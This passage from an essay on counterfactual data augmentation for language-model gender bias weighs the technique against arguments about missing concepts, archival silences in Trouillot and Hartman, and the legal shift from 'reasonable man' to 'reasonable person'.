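Fricker's example also counts against relying on a simple headcount of authors. Wood could read and write, and an official had asked her for her reasons, but she lacked a group of women comparing their experiences. A corpus could contain thousands of texts by women who each thought she was the only one with her problem.

The best objection is that people describe things long before they name them. In *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861), Harriet Jacobs, who had escaped from slavery, described in detail how her enslaver began whispering obscenities to her when she was fifteen. A January 1773 petition to the governor and legislature of Massachusetts on behalf of enslaved people stated that they had no property, wives, children, city or country. Striking women at the cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, sang in 1836 that they would not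 be slaves. In "Two Kinds of Unknowing" (2011), Mason argues against Fricker that groups without a publicly recognised concept may still understand their own situation well. Perhaps, then, a model that generalises across many scattered complaints could find what they have in common, as the women at Cornell did.

This is good evidence that the experience left traces, but it gives less support to CDA, because the traces come from members of the group. Jacobs's book is a reason to find more such books and give them more weight. The Lowell song is a particularly awkward case for automatic swapping. The strikers made it by changing the words of a comic song about a girl who did not want to be a nun. Their version expressed a new point of view because they chose which words to substitute, and no list would have paired "nun" with "slave".

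Naming also involves more than finding a pattern. By most accounts, the group at Cornell chose "harassment" because it covered subtle and persistent conduct as well as force. They were deciding which incidents belonged together, and their decision helped turn private embarrassments into a wrong for which an employer could be liable. A model might group the same complaints under "unwanted attention" or "friction with colleagues", and the text alone would not show that either label was worse than "harassment".

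Researchers could adapt the earlier test on excluded writers to measure how much the missing word matters. They could train a model only on text from before 1975, give it Wood's account, and ask what, if anything, her employer had done wrong. A good answer would weaken the argument from missing words. But if the model answered well only after researchers added working women's memoirs and letters to the training text, the improvement would be due to that testimony.

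### Silence in the archive

In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argues that silences enter history at four points: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to tell a story, and when they decide which stories matter. At each point some people have more power than others, so the gaps follow a pattern.

Trouillot's main case is the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people overthrew French rule. In 1790, a colonist named La Barre assured his wife in France that the enslaved people around him were calm and obedient and that a revolt was impossible. The uprising began the next year. Trouillot argues that most Europeans could not conceive of such a revolution even while it was happening, and that later historians long played it down.

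A model trained on letters like La Barre's would learn to describe enslaved people as content, and an enslaved persona built from those letters would sound content. Swapping the racial terms would produce a Black colonist who reports that his white slaves are calm. A likelihood filter based on such a model would tend to reject an accurate account of the coming revolution. Reweighting would require letters written by enslaved people.

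Historians do learn about silenced people from the records of those who silenced them. This is the main objection to treating gaps in an archive as final, and it is a serious one. Trouillot notes that the colonists who denied the possibility of revolution also took practical precautions against resistance, and a careful reader can compare the precautions with the denials. Court records can be used similarly. Missouri law barred Celia from testifying at her own trial, so the jury heard her account only from men who had questioned her, but historians still know a good deal of what she said.

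The success of such work depends on knowing how the record came about. *Why You Can't Model Away Bias* (Bode 2020) describes a dispute over this in the quantitative study of literature. Some scholars hold that a data set needs critical and historical examination before anyone looks for statistical patterns in it, while others think statistical analysis can produce historical insight with little or no such examination. The information needed to correct a corpus often has to come from outside it. Riddell and Bassett could measure the missing novels of the 1830s because they had exhaustive lists of what publishers had issued. They could not have identified the missing novels from the digital libraries alone.

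For some people there is almost no outside record either. In "Venus in Two Acts" (2008), Saidiya Hartman writes about two girls who died on a slave ship, the *Recovery*. A London court tried the captain for their murder in 1792 and acquitted him. The proceedings record little about one of the girls beyond the name Venus, which she had not chosen. Hartman had passed over her in an earlier book, and in this essay she asks what anyone could responsibly write about her.

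Hartman wanted to describe the two girls as friends who comforted each other. She decided against it because the story would have consoled her and her readers, but she could not have known whether it was true. In the method she calls critical fabulation, she rearranges what the archive contains and imagines what might have happened, but she makes clear what is uncertain and leaves some gaps unfilled. Readers learn about the girls and about why so little record of them survives.

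If a language model wrote a diary in Venus's voice, nothing in the record could confirm or correct what it said about her in particular. The diary might be moving, and parts of it might even be plausible, since historians know much about conditions on slave ships in general. Informed guesses about groups and circumstances are compatible with Trouillot's and Hartman's arguments, but treating those guesses as recovered testimony is not.

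### From "reasonable man" to "reasonable person"

Courts have made a similar substitution, and lawyers have argued for decades about what it changed. In negligence law, people are at fault if they take less care than a "reasonable man" would have taken. In the late twentieth century, courts in English-speaking countries increasingly wrote "reasonable person" instead.

In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a US federal appeals court decided that the gender-neutral wording "reasonable person" was not enough. Kerry Ellison worked for the tax service in California. A colleague she barely knew pestered her, handed her a note saying he had cried over her, and later sent her a long letter that frightened her. The trial judge called the conduct trivial and dismissed her case. The appeals court reversed that decision and held that judges should ask how a reasonable woman would have seen the conduct. It reasoned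 that because women are much more often victims of rape and sexual assault, a woman may understandably worry about where such attention will lead. It wrote that a sex-blind reasonable person standard "tends to be male-biased".

One judge dissented. He thought "reasonable man" had traditionally referred to the average adult of either sex, and that the law needed a term that applied to everybody. He saw the change to "person" as making explicit what the standard already meant, while the majority thought the neutral word covered up a male standard. On either view, the substitution left the content much as it was.

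Mayo Moran's *Rethinking the Reasonable Person* (2003) explains how that can happen. Moran argues that judges deciding what a reasonable person would do often fall back on what they consider normal. In *McHale v. Watson* (1966), one of her cases, a twelve-year-old boy threw a sharpened piece of metal at a post and it hit a girl in the eye. The High Court of Australia found him not negligent. One judge reasoned that people must accept the risk that "boys of twelve may behave as boys of twelve behave". Moran argues that courts have tended to excuse carelessness in boys as natural while expecting more caution from girls. Changing "boys" to "children" would make the judge's sentence neutral, but a judge reading it still wouldn't know how much care to expect.

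Moran had to argue for changing the rule. The proposal is to separate what is reasonable from what is ordinary, and to ask whether someone showed too little concern for the interests of others.

The later history is more favourable to the neutral wording. In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), the US Supreme Court used "reasonable person" and still ruled for a woman whose employer had harassed her. In 1998 it asked about a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position, considering all the circumstances, which lets a court consider much of what the majority in *Ellison* cared about. Critics of "reasonable woman" feared that it would make one kind of woman the standard for all women. The neutral term may have made it easier for lawyers to argue that women's experience belonged in the standard. But they still had to present the evidence and make the argument, and "person" could have kept its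 old meaning if they had not.

### The case for CDA as a limited tool

A method can be well worth using even if it cannot recover lost perspectives. Suppose a company trains a program to sort job applications, and the program ranks women lower because most engineers in its training text are men. Adding copies of that text with the genders swapped can reduce the error, which benefits the women who apply whether or not anyone ever recovers what a woman of 1850 would have written about engineering.

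CDA also takes little work. Lu and colleagues removed most of the occupation bias in one model using only a word list and a few grammar rules. Finding, transcribing and licensing neglected texts by women takes years. CDA adds so little to that work that a developer seldom has to choose between the two.

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, gives a reason why such an intervention is necessary. He notes that nurses in the United States today are healthcare workers, are likely to wear blue at work, and are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first statement is part of the meaning of "nurse", and the second is a fact that anyone may use. In many settings, though, it would be wrong to use the third to guess that a woman in a dress is a nurse. Training a model to predict words gives it no basis for telling these statements apart,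 so people have to supply the distinction. CDA does this crudely, by encoding the rule that a pronoun should not predict a job. Resnik doubts that any current method can do more than reduce the problem, and swapping pronouns would not remove the association between nurses and dresses.

The constitutive view lends CDA some unexpected support. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write that mathematics counts as a male subject and that this is the problem antidiscrimination rules should address. If such associations are part of what sex means in a society, weakening them in widely read text could change that meaning slightly. The experiments on CDA do not test whether text from language models has this effect on its readers.

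The drawback of CDA is that it removes information. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) argue that developers face a hard choice, because a model may spread any biases left in place, but removing them may also remove accurate and morally useful information about how people speak and behave. They imagine a camera that blurs anything immoral, so that a picture of a robbery no longer shows the robber. Swapping the genders in a history of women's suffrage similarly hides who was denied the vote. Deery and Bailey generally prefer to leave the model alone and correct its effects, much as orchestras have musicians audition behind a screen to keep judges' biases from affecting the result.

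CDA can work rather like the screen if developers apply it narrowly, for example by rewriting only the examples used to teach a finished model a particular task, as Qian and colleagues also did. In a program that sorts job applications, this applies the correction to the decision where sex should not matter. The text from which the model learned about the past stays unchanged, including its record of who could and could not vote. But the old associations also remain in the underlying model and may carry over into other programs built on it.

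Qian and colleagues call their work something of an existence proof that rewriting with a trained model is useful. They acknowledge that their books and Wikipedia text may mainly cover topics of interest to educated people with some influence, and may leave out other people's topics. Their approach, they write, "can only weaken associations inherited from the data sources we use", and they hope to try it on sources with a wider range of topics.

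"Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP" warns of "fairwashing", in which people declare a model fair because it passes an incomplete test, and admits that names such as FairBERTa and fairscore could encourage this. The same could happen with a corpus in which gendered words have been swapped. A developer who took equal numbers of "he" and "she" as proof that the corpus was fair would have less reason to look for the petitions, memoirs and songs that a swap cannot supply.
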